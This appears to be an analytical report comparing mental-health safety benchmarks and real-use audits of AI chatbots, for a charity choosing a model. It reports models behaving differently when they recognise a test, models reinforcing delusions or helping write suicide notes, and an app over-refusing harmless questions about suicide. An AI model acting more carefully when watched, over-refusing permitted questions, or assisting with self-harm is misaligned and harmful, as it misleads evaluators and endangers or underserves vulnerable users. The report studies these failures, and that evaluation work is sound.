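Mpathic's announcement gives too little information to judge how reliable these differences are. It omits the scores, their margins of error, and how often the clinicians agreed with each other. It also doesn't make clear whether each of the six models went through 300 role plays or the 300 were split among them, about 50 each. If two models each failed 10% of the time, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them would be about 5 percentage points with 300 independent conversations per model and 12 points with 50. The narrow result on misinformation could easily be due to chance.

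### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 newer models for Scale AI, the company behind FORTRESS. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the test's 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, from grief to planning a suicide.

DistressBench is only partly a multi-turn test, and its conversations are short. In 299 of them, the user sends a single message. The other 419 have more than one user message, and 416 of those have exactly three. The user's messages are fixed in advance. The model under test writes every reply, but only its last reply counts toward the score.

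Each conversation has its own rubric of about ten criteria, such as giving the number of a particular crisis line. A language model drafted most of the rubrics, and clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the draft criteria, added many more and set the weights. Three judge models vote on whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns. The table shows the best model from each developer:

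| Place out of 25 | Model | Developer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 88.4% | 87.5–89.3 |
| 4 | Inkling | Thinking Machines | 78.5% | 77.4–79.5 |
| 5 | Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 77.6% | 76.6–78.7 |
| 6 | GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 76.4% | 75.3–77.5 |
| 7 | Kimi K2P6 | Moonshot | 75.2% | 74.1–76.3 |
| 12 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 71.6% | 70.2–72.9 |
| 14 | GLM-5 | Zhipu | 71.2% | 70.0–72.3 |
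| 15 | DeepSeek v4 Flash | DeepSeek | 69.7% | 68.5–70.9 |
| 18 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 68.9% | 67.6–70.2 |
| 23 | Mistral Large | Mistral | 59.1% | 57.6–60.5 |

Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, made the top three models. One of the three judges, the most lenient, was also a Meta model. Rein and colleagues found that Muse Spark 1.2 stayed first without the Meta judge, and that a panel of three other judges produced the same top five in the same order. These checks are reassuring about the judges, but they can't show whether the criteria happen to suit Meta's models.

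### What the 35% figure means

DistressBench became known for one number, 35%. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, wrote in *TIME* that the study showed chatbots spot distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, made the stronger claim that in about 35% of conversations the models recognised a suicidal user but did not direct them to a hotline.

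The models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 scored conversations. In 35.3% of these, the last reply still missed at least one of the resource criteria. For example, it might have recommended a therapist when the clinician wanted a crisis line.

Rein and colleagues read 200 of the conversations with a missed criterion. In 77% of them, the model had named a crisis line or emergency service. In 18%, the last reply offered no route to human help, and in 5.5%, none of the replies offered one. If the sample is representative, models offered no route at all in about 2% of the conversations in which they recognised the crisis. That is still a serious failure for a support line, but much rarer than the headlines suggest. The miss rate, 35.3% overall, is more useful for comparing models, since it ranged from 15.9% for the best to 69.6% for the worst.

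Voss also claimed that models became less likely to refer users the longer a conversation ran. Scores were lower for multi-turn conversations than for single messages (68.5% against 74.2%), but the conversations and rubrics also differed. Rein and colleagues had asked clinicians to rate each turn, then withdrew the analysis because the clinicians agreed barely more than expected by chance.

### How the winner changes within one test

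DistressBench can also show which of an evaluator's decisions affect the choice of model, because Rein and colleagues rescored the same replies in several ways. Weighting every criterion equally or using different judges hardly changed the order of the models, but adjusting for length changed it a lot.

Muse Spark 1.2 writes long replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across all the models, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. When Rein and colleagues statistically adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first to seventh and GPT-5.6 Terra came first. They think the adjustment probably goes too far, because including a crisis number or a safety plan makes a reply longer, and that seems right. But the charity runs its service by text message, where 747 words would fill about 25 standard texts, so the length itself might be a fault for its users.

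There is little evidence that meeting more criteria makes a reply better overall. Clinicians judged that the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and the ones they wouldn't send met 58.2%. The gap is in the expected direction but small, and the clinicians' agreement on which replies to send was barely better than chance.

The treatment of missing replies matters particularly for Claude Fable 5, which returned nothing in up to 7.5% of its attempts, apparently because a filter blocked the conversation. The rate was 34.2% for conversations with an escalating user and 0.8% for those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues scored missing replies as zero, which put the model 16th. Counting only the replies it gave would have raised its score from 69.4% to 75.3%, about level with seventh place. Zero is the right score when a person is left without an answer. However,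 the filter could belong either to Anthropic or to the service through which Scale AI reached the model, so a deployer with different access might never encounter it.

Many of the remaining differences are too small to matter. Rein and colleagues compared each model with the one ranked just below it and found a reliable difference in only 11 of 24 cases. They therefore sorted the models into 12 bands and advised against comparing models within a band. This is good advice for neighbouring models but too strict for models at opposite ends of a large band, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5, whose 95% intervals (72.5–74.7 and 70.0–72.3) don't overlap.

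### The tests side by side

The table below adds four tests to mPACT and DistressBench. The first two are SIM-VAIL and MindEval, whose designs are described in the previous section. Sword Health lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among MindEval's models. The third is the current version of VERA-MH. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) ran it with 100 personas instead of the original ten. For the fourth, the non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations.

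The table leaves out tests that covered only two or three models. It also leaves out OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which belongs with the other benchmarks that model developers made.

| Test and date | Maker | Models | Turns | Scorer and behaviour scored | Leader or main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval, 2025 | Sword Health | 12, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 or 40 | Judge model: quality of therapy | All averaged below 4 out of 6 |
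| SIM-VAIL, 2026 | University of Oxford and others | 9, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Up to 10 | Judge model: concerning behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| mPACT, May 2026 | mpathic | 6, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Mistral Medium 3 | 10 to 15 (suicide risk) | Clinicians: help and harm | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on suicide risk and eating disorders, GPT-5.2 on misinformation |
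| VERA-MH, May 2026 | Spring Health | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 | Up to 30 | Judge model: safe response to suicide risk | Separate ratings on five dimensions |
| Transluce's evaluation, August 2026 | Transluce | 77 variants released from May 2024 to July 2026 | About 10 on average | 14 behaviours with suicidal, psychotic or manic users | Newer models much better in obvious crises |
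| DistressBench, October 2026 | Scale AI | 25, including Muse Spark 1.2, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 to 5 | Three judge models: share of clinicians' criteria met | Muse Spark 1.2 |

A charity that read only SIM-VAIL would have chosen Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one that read only DistressBench would choose Muse Spark 1.2. This doesn't show that the two tests disagree, because DistressBench didn't include Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 came 20th on DistressBench. The table doesn't show whether this is because the newer model is worse, its rivals have improved, or DistressBench rewards something that SIM-VAIL doesn't.

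The last explanation is probably at least part of the answer. SIM-VAIL scores how concerning a model's behaviour is, so a brief, kind and rather empty reply could do well. The same reply would lose marks on DistressBench for every missing step. On avoiding harmful suggestions, DistressBench's best model scored 97.0% and the median model 94.5%, so a test of that alone would barely separate the 25 models. The gap was much wider on taking steps to calm the crisis, where the best model scored 74.6% and the median model 46.0%.

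Developers may also have trained their models to a different standard from the one the clinicians had in mind. Rein and colleagues showed each model one of its own replies that had failed a criterion, next to a reply that had passed. The model could nearly always identify which reply met the criterion when told what it was, but usually picked its own when asked only which was better. This pattern accounted for 85% of the lost marks in the analysis. Models often defended leaving out a resource, for instance. Some of these defences could be correct, since sending every sad person to a crisis line has drawbacks too. An evaluator who took that view would write different criteria and might well rank a different model as safest.

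The tests come closest to contradicting each other on Chinese models. Transluce found that these models performed worse overall, reinforced delusions more often and rarely directed users to human support, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*. On DistressBench, the Chinese models Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2P6 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and every Claude model. Delusions are a larger part of Transluce's test, which might explain some of the difference, but both tests measure whether a model directs people to human help. The two evaluators may also have tested different versions of the models. A buyer who had ruled out Chinese models because of Transluce's findings would have reason to reconsider them after seeing the DistressBench scores.

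### Reading a rank correlation

When two tests do share many models, evaluators often summarise how well the rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1.

For DistressBench's 25 models, the original ranking and the one from the new judges had a correlation of 0.996. The squared differences in rank add up to about 10, the same as if five pairs of neighbouring models had swapped places. The original ranking's correlation with the length-adjusted one was 0.88, which corresponds to a sum of about 312. The charity would have bought a different model if it had used the length-adjusted ranking, even though many researchers would call 0.88 strong agreement.

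Two rankings can have an even higher correlation and still disagree about which model is safest. Suppose the leader falls from first to seventh, the next six models each move up one place, and the other 18 stay put. The squared differences in rank add up to 36 + 6 = 42, and the correlation is 0.98. The formula gives no special weight to first place, the only place that matters to a buyer who picks the top model. It also ignores the gaps between scores, so a swap between two nearly equal models counts as much as a swap between two very different ones. A buyer should therefore ask which models came near the top in both rankings and how far apart their scores were.

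When two tests share few models, a high correlation between their rankings is very weak evidence that they agree. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any given ranking, so two unrelated tests would reach that level by chance one time in six. Most pairs of tests in the table share fewer than four models. SIM-VAIL and mPACT share Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH share Grok 4. DistressBench's 25 models include none of those named for mPACT or VERA-MH.

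### Where the tests agree

SIM-VAIL and mPACT agree about Claude Sonnet 4.5 on suicide risk and eating disorders. SIM-VAIL used a simulated user and a judge model, while mPACT used clinicians in both roles, so errors peculiar to language models can't easily explain the shared result. This is probably the best support any single model has from separate multi-turn tests, although the model dates from 2025.

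The tests agree more about what models do badly than about which model is safest. Mpathic found that leading models generally avoided harm and often recognised distress, but their responses fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. DistressBench showed the same pattern in 25 later models. Rein and colleagues cite a study by Bentley and colleagues that ran VERA-MH on ten general-purpose models. The models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care. The charity can expect this weakness whichever model it picks, so it would be wise to build the handover to a volunteer into the service itself.

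There is also good evidence that recent models are safer than those of 2024. Newer models mostly did better in SIM-VAIL. Transluce also found improvement in obvious crises. Earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 had reinforced delusions in up to 82% of its simulated chats. In another test, a simulated user believed he was living in a simulation. IBTimes UK reported that only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were rated low-risk and high-safety, while GPT-4o suggested contacting a paranormal investigator. GPT-4o also scored near the bottom of a single-prompt test by the company Rosebud, on which Gemini 3 Preview scored 100%, according to John Koetsier's *Fixing AI’s massive suicide problem*.

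The rule is much less reliable for small updates. On DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9%, clearly below version 1.2. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5, but only because it returned fewer blank replies. On the conversations both versions answered, the newer one did slightly worse (72.6% against 74.9%). When a supplier replaces one version with the next, a deployer can't assume the service has become safer and should repeat its own tests.

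Agreement about the weakest models may be more useful to the charity than any agreement about the best. Grok 4 had the worst average in SIM-VAIL, Grok 4.1 was among the two weakest models in mPACT's misinformation test, and Grok models scored near the bottom in Rosebud's test. These are different versions and a later one could be much better, but the charity would need good new evidence to shortlist a Grok model. It could reject any model that does badly on two tests relevant to its users, then compare the rest on conversations like its own, with replies short enough to send by text.

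## Test results compared with deployed products and real conversations

Nearly all the multi-turn tests described so far ran on bare models, most through an API. The charity's users will text a finished service, some for months. A few studies have compared test results with finished products or real conversations. They cover few companies and measure different things, but they are the best guide to how well a score predicts behavior outside the test.

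### Transluce's evaluation

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation was also a simulation, but it was more closely tied to real use. According to Axios' *Study*, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations themselves. These patterns helped make the 157 simulated users more realistic. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult edge cases.

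Transluce defined the test's 14 behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are less clear-cut, such as helping with fiction about suicide. If the 50,000 conversations were spread evenly, each of the 77 model variants (from eight developers) had about 650 conversations, but only about four with any one simulated user. The results for a whole model are therefore much more reliable than those for one kind of person.

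Transluce found almost no cases in which the newest models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected users with human help more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because the newest models differ so much from each other, the charity can't choose one just because it is recent.

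As with SIM-VAIL's results, neither range estimates how often real users get such replies. Some of the older models have been linked to suicides and psychosis among people who used the consumer apps. The developers have since removed these models from the apps, so Transluce could only test them through the API, and the apps may have behaved differently at the time.

The newest models still do badly when a user presents their situation as a practical or creative task. They often help with a story about suicide even when the details suggest that it is about the user, and a few still help to write farewell notes. Axios reported that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge someone to seek support and then write the note. Such a reply could pass a rubric that gives most of its points for including a crisis number. The charity should expect requests like these,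 since a person who asks for help wording a letter to their children may not mention suicide.

### The same model through an API and in an app

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access under signed agreements so it could compare their APIs with their consumer apps. Apart from banners showing crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the APIs.

This suggests that API tests don't badly understate the safety of the apps. It also means that an organisation building on an API probably isn't missing a hidden layer that makes the app's replies much better. The API doesn't include the app's banners, however, so the organisation would have to build its own.

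An audit at McGill University gave more mixed results. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried to extract harmful content from several chatbots, using the same multi-turn attacks on the API and app versions of each. The attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 38% in the app. For Gemini, the figures were 62% and 67%. If each version faced 60 attacks, as Anthropic's API did, the 95% margin of error on each gap is about 17 percentage points, so chance could easily explain Gemini's gap but probably not ChatGPT's.

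But Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the ChatGPT app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5. They say they can't tell whether the model or the app's extra protections caused the difference in results. Their attacks also represent someone determined to get harmful content, quite unlike most people on a support line.

Products can differ far more than this when people are part of the design. *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) describes an assessment of five mental health apps by the non-profit Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory. The researchers used test accounts to check whether each app recognised warning signs and directed the user to suitable help. The underlying technology was similar, but the two apps designed for schools, Sonar and Alongside, did much better than the three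 sold directly to consumers. The school apps were rated minimal and low risk, while Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* rated the consumer app Wysa "Unacceptable", partly for celebrating eating-disorder behaviours.

On Sonar, students text with a human coach, and the AI only suggests replies and flags concerns. Alongside has a chatbot, but it alerts school staff when a conversation becomes high-risk and turns off the chat if a student sends more than 60 messages in under three hours. The charity could copy both of Alongside's rules whichever model it buys. But test accounts can't show whether a counsellor answers the alert in time, and five apps are too few to show which feature caused the difference in results. Alongside also had trouble spotting signs of eating disorders, and human oversight doesn't help much if the software doesn't flag the problem.

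### How a tested configuration can differ from the deployed one

Evaluators often leave out parts of a product on purpose. Anthropic, for example, tested OpenAI's models through the public API because it wanted to study the models rather than the products. That is sensible for research, but a deployer then has to work out what the test left out.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the safety report for a new version of ChatGPT, describes tests for disallowed content that OpenAI ran without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. The new GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor in every category except gore and sexual content. For sexual content, OpenAI relies on an extra safeguard in ChatGPT to keep the most graphic material from users. Someone building a children's service would need to find out whether that safeguard comes with the model.

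OpenAI also runs its safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting in use, where the model does the least work on a problem before it replies. It chose this setting because it accounts for the vast majority of ChatGPT use, which makes the scores more relevant to ordinary users. Paying customers can choose a higher setting with a slider, and a deployer may do the same through the API. More reasoning might help a model notice an indirect hint about suicide, but MindEval found no reliable advantage for models that reason at length, so a higher setting may not be safer.

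A model's name doesn't always identify a single version. In August 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use, one from July and one from August, and which one people got depended on the OpenAI product they used. A published score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could be for either version. OpenAI announced this change, but a supplier can also alter a system prompt or filter without telling its customers.

Some evidence suggests that a deployed model's behaviour changes between announced releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single release than between releases, though the largest jumps came with new releases. The researchers, all at OpenAI, mention system prompt updates as one possible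 cause of the variation within a release. Users may also have been asking for different things. A deployer who tests a service only at launch could miss either kind of change.

### Models that recognise a test

A score can also mislead if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort complete conversations into tests and ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from each kind of test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

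The tests were easy to recognise because they looked like exams or asked for a file called "solution.py". They covered coding, maths and various kinds of misconduct, but not mental health. Messages from simulated patients contain fewer obvious clues that they are tests, and the doctors in the SIM-VAIL study found most of them plausible. A model could still detect clues that doctors miss, such as a user never changing the subject.

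A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In tests designed to catch misconduct, GPT-5.2's private reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. GPT-5.2 could identify tests much more often than this when asked. But a model might adjust its behaviour without stating why.

The risk for the charity is that a model could be more careful with a simulated suicidal user than with a real one. Researchers could check for this by running the same kind of detector on the transcripts Transluce has released. They would need similar conversations with real people for comparison, because otherwise the detector might treat any conversation about suicide as a test.

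### Replaying real conversations

One way round this problem is to test a model on real conversations. To predict how GPT-5.4 would behave in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues took a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2. They cut each one off after a message from the user and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A judge model then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers measured the same rates in GPT-5.4's real conversations and compared them with the earlier ones.

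They also checked how well OpenAI's usual tests would have done. These use "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, and asked whether each method had correctly predicted a rise or a fall:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Replaying real conversations | 92% |
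| Challenging prompts | 54% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is probably the most direct evidence that a developer's score on difficult prompts can be a very poor predictor of whether real misbehaviour will increase. However, the comparison may rest on few cases, since the percentages are consistent with 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13.

For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous release, mainly because many rates barely changed. Its worst estimate was too low by a factor of 21. The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how a user would have responded or what the model would have done next. The sample excluded API and business customers, whose users may be quite different from ChatGPT's.

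Simulated tests and real use can give conflicting results, which makes it difficult to choose between them. In simulated conversations with a user who pushed for bad replies, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

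The simulation may have exaggerated a problem that ordinary users rarely encounter. The online trial may also have been too small to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, OpenAI would need about 2,300 conversations about self-harm with each model. If one conversation in a thousand was about self-harm, the trial would need about 2.3 million conversations per model. OpenAI has more than enough users for this, but it doesn't report the trial's size or a margin of error.

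Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They tested five OpenAI models on 19 kinds of failure, including some related to mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The resulting rates were typically off by a factor of about three, which is surprisingly good for data that old.

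WildChat conversations were less useful for choosing a model. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each kind of failure, the rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57. With five models, the correlation is roughly that low if the best model drops to third and the last two swap places. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample provides little evidence about long exchanges. A support line that could lawfully use its own past conversations would have a much better source.

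### Twenty thousand conversations with one product

Replaying a conversation still produces replies that nobody received. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined replies that people did receive, from a mental health app called Ash. Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes the app. They first ran four published test sets on the model behind Ash and on three general models from OpenAI. A judge model scored the replies:

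| Test and behaviour counted | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions about suicide: answers directly | 11.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 60.2% |
| Prompts about suicide and self-harm: harmful reply | 0.4% | 12.0% | 44.0% | 29.0% |
| Prompts about eating disorders: harmful reply | 8.4% | 18.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% |
| Prompts about drugs and alcohol: harmful reply | 9.9% | 31.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
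| SimpleSafetyTests, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders: unsafe reply | 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated attempts to get suicide methods: unsafe reply | 0.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Ash looks best in the first row, but much of its apparent safety on this test is over-refusal. Some of the questions were harmless, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. The OpenAI models always answered the questions that clinicians had put in the lowest risk group, while Ash answered about 5% of the time. Ash gave direct answers to only 27% of the next group, which included a question from someone worried about a suicidal friend. The paper's abstract nevertheless counts direct answers, even to harmless questions, as "enabling or harmful content".

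The second, third and fourth rows are better evidence for Ash because they count harmful replies, but the figures for GPT-5.2 are inconsistent. On eating disorders, Stamatis and colleagues report 84 harmful replies out of 1,000 from Ash and 540 out of 1,000 from GPT-5.2. Those counts give a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far two rates differ beyond chance) of about 480, but they report 847. Ash would still be well ahead whether the counts or the statistic is right, but a buyer should be wary of quoting the exact rates.

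For the second part of the study, the researchers sampled 20,000 real conversations from users who had consented. The full app has a separate classifier, a program that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm in users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources. A judge model read every conversation four times, and psychologists then reviewed those that it had flagged but the app's classifier had missed:

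| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags needed, out of four readings | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the app's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three failures concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user typed only the letters "SH" in the last message. In another, the app persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no crisis number.

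Three failures out of 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015%, but most of those conversations involved no risk. Stamatis and colleagues also give a rate of 0.38%, which is three out of the 800 flagged conversations, but many of those involved no risk either. A fairer denominator would be the 80 conversations in which psychologists confirmed a risk plus the 456 that the classifier caught. If all 456 involved a genuine risk, the rate would be about 0.56%, which is still low.

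The app needed two safeguards because the classifier missed 80 of those 536 conversations, or 15%. The conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The charity could use the same arrangement, with a separate program checking for risk in case the model misses it.

### Why the real failure rate was lower

Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failure rates were far higher on the tests than in real use. The numbers support this, but the tests and the audit of real use measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that the tests exaggerated the danger of the same behaviour. The tests covered the model alone, while the audit covered the whole app, including its classifier. Most test prompts were dangerous by design. The tests counted harmful or direct answers as failures, whereas the audit counted conversations in which a person at risk got no crisis resources. In the audit,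 a reply that encouraged self-harm under a banner with a crisis number would have counted as a success. The researchers themselves warn against judging safety by whether a reply contains hotline text.

The failure rate is also a lower bound, as they acknowledge, because psychologists read none of the 19,200 conversations that fell below the judge model's threshold. Even if they had read 3,000 of these at random and found no failures, up to about 19 could remain, six times as many as the audit found. The stricter rule in December may also have hidden borderline cases like the three from September, so finding no failures in December isn't good evidence that the app had improved.

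Slingshot AI benefits from a finding that its app is safer in use than tests suggest, and the authors who work there made or helped make most of the decisions that affect the result. They report enough detail for readers to recalculate the rates, and they describe the three failures frankly. Outside researchers could repeat the review with a random sample of unflagged conversations. Without similar data for ChatGPT, though, the audit can't show whether Ash is safer than a general chatbot in real use.

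A mental health label does not establish that an app is safer than a general model, so it is a poor substitute for testing the product. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* describes a 2025 study in which therapy-focused chatbots did worse than general models on basic safety. When a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges, one of the therapy chatbots gave the height of a bridge.

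### Months of messages

In August 2025, after a 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that the teenager had talked with ChatGPT for months and sent it over 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The lawsuit over his death alleges that ChatGPT gave him instructions for a method of suicide and offered to help write a note. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reported that OpenAI and Google, which face several such lawsuits, deny that their chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves. Florida has also sued OpenAI, according to Axios.

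If the allegations are true, they show that a widely used product can fail in this way over months, which no test of 10 or 20 turns could have established. They don't show how often this happens. Cases reach court because someone has died or been seriously harmed, so they leave out people whom a chatbot helped or who ignored its bad advice. A product with more users will also tend to face more lawsuits, even if it is no more dangerous. The charity therefore can't compare two models by counting court cases, and it shouldn't assume that a model with no cases is safe.

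In October 2025, OpenAI published results from a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more stable. This would be good evidence of drift in the August version if the later messages were no harder to answer than the earlier ones.

OpenAI also had clinicians compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers in conversations about mental health, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. These are relative reductions, so if half of GPT-4o's answers had been undesirable, 24% to 31% of GPT-5's would still have been. More recently, OpenAI has tested with simulated users that adapt to the model, and it scores every reply in these conversations instead of only the last.

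These changes address a real weakness, but 40 turns is still far fewer than 3,000 messages, and even a longer test wouldn't show what happens to the user. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, written by psychiatrists and colleagues, notes that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. It proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs and how strongly they want to continue. It also proposes linking donated transcripts to health records to see who later needed hospital treatment or harmed themselves.

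Even the number of conversations that could do this kind of harm is uncertain. According to epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), some analyses suggest that mental health comes up extremely rarely in chats with AI, while others suggest that emotional reliance is close to routine. The estimate depends largely on whether everyday venting counts. The charity has an easier job because it knows why people contact it and, with their consent, could call them a week later to ask how they are doing.

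## Benchmarks made by the developers being compared

Model A's developer wrote the test that the charity started with. A real example is MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released on 23 September 2026. In OpenAI's results, its GPT-6 Astra came first with 57.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.4%. Anyone choosing between the two would want to know how much of the 4.9-point gap is due to OpenAI having made the test.

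### How MentalHealthBench works

MentalHealthBench closely resembles HealthBench, the general medical test that OpenAI released in May 2025. HealthBench's 5,000 conversations came partly from synthetic generation and partly from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model writes one reply, as OpenAI explains in HLTH's *OpenAI Launches HealthBench to Evaluate Healthcare AI Safety* (2025). Replies are graded on criteria from doctors, each of which is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. TechRound reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the scoring. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned.

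When OpenAI launched HealthBench, it said that models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark" (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). This claim applies only to responses to the benchmark's examples, where a doctor who writes a short, sensible answer may meet fewer criteria than a model that covers everything.

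The newer test has 1,215 synthetic conversations. The users are adults, teenagers aged 13 to 17, carers and clinicians. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 53.5% of the conversations are non-acute, 18.2% are highly serious and 28.3% are emergencies. That makes about 344 emergencies, compared with about 15 conversations about suicidal crisis in HealthBench.

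More than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries wrote the 5,262 criteria. For each conversation, two of them independently drafted criteria and a third reviewed the drafts. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, depending on its clinical importance. Each conversation has only about four criteria, compared with nearly ten in HealthBench, so a single decision by the judge can change a conversation's score a lot.

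In MentalHealthBench, the model under test reads an existing conversation and writes a single reply, so the test can't measure how a model's behaviour changes over a long exchange. OpenAI collected four such replies from each model and had one of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, score them. OpenAI has other tests for changes in behaviour, and its October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists MentalHealthBench separately from the tests with simulated users.

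Chance is unlikely to explain Astra's lead. If scores on single conversations had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two models would be about 2.4 points. A larger test would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not correct for OpenAI's choices if they happen to favour its own models.

### The property and the cases

OpenAI chose what MentalHealthBench measures. It argues that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria, which left a gap for everyday matters such as stress and difficult relationships. MentalHealthBench therefore also rewards asking for context, giving practical guidance and respecting the user's autonomy. These are reasonable goals for ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each week.

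OpenAI has also been training its models to do these things. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced replies that "fall short of our desired behavior" by 65% to 80%. A company that has spent a year training towards one idea of good support will naturally use the same idea when it writes a test. Another developer might think a model should say less and hand over to a human sooner, and its models would lose points for doing so.

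OpenAI's main safeguard was consultation. Besides the clinicians, it asked 44 adults from 16 countries, all of whom had used AI for emotional support, for their views on the non-acute conversations. It didn't let an outside body choose which property to measure, and a clinician who writes criteria for one conversation can't change what the whole test measures.

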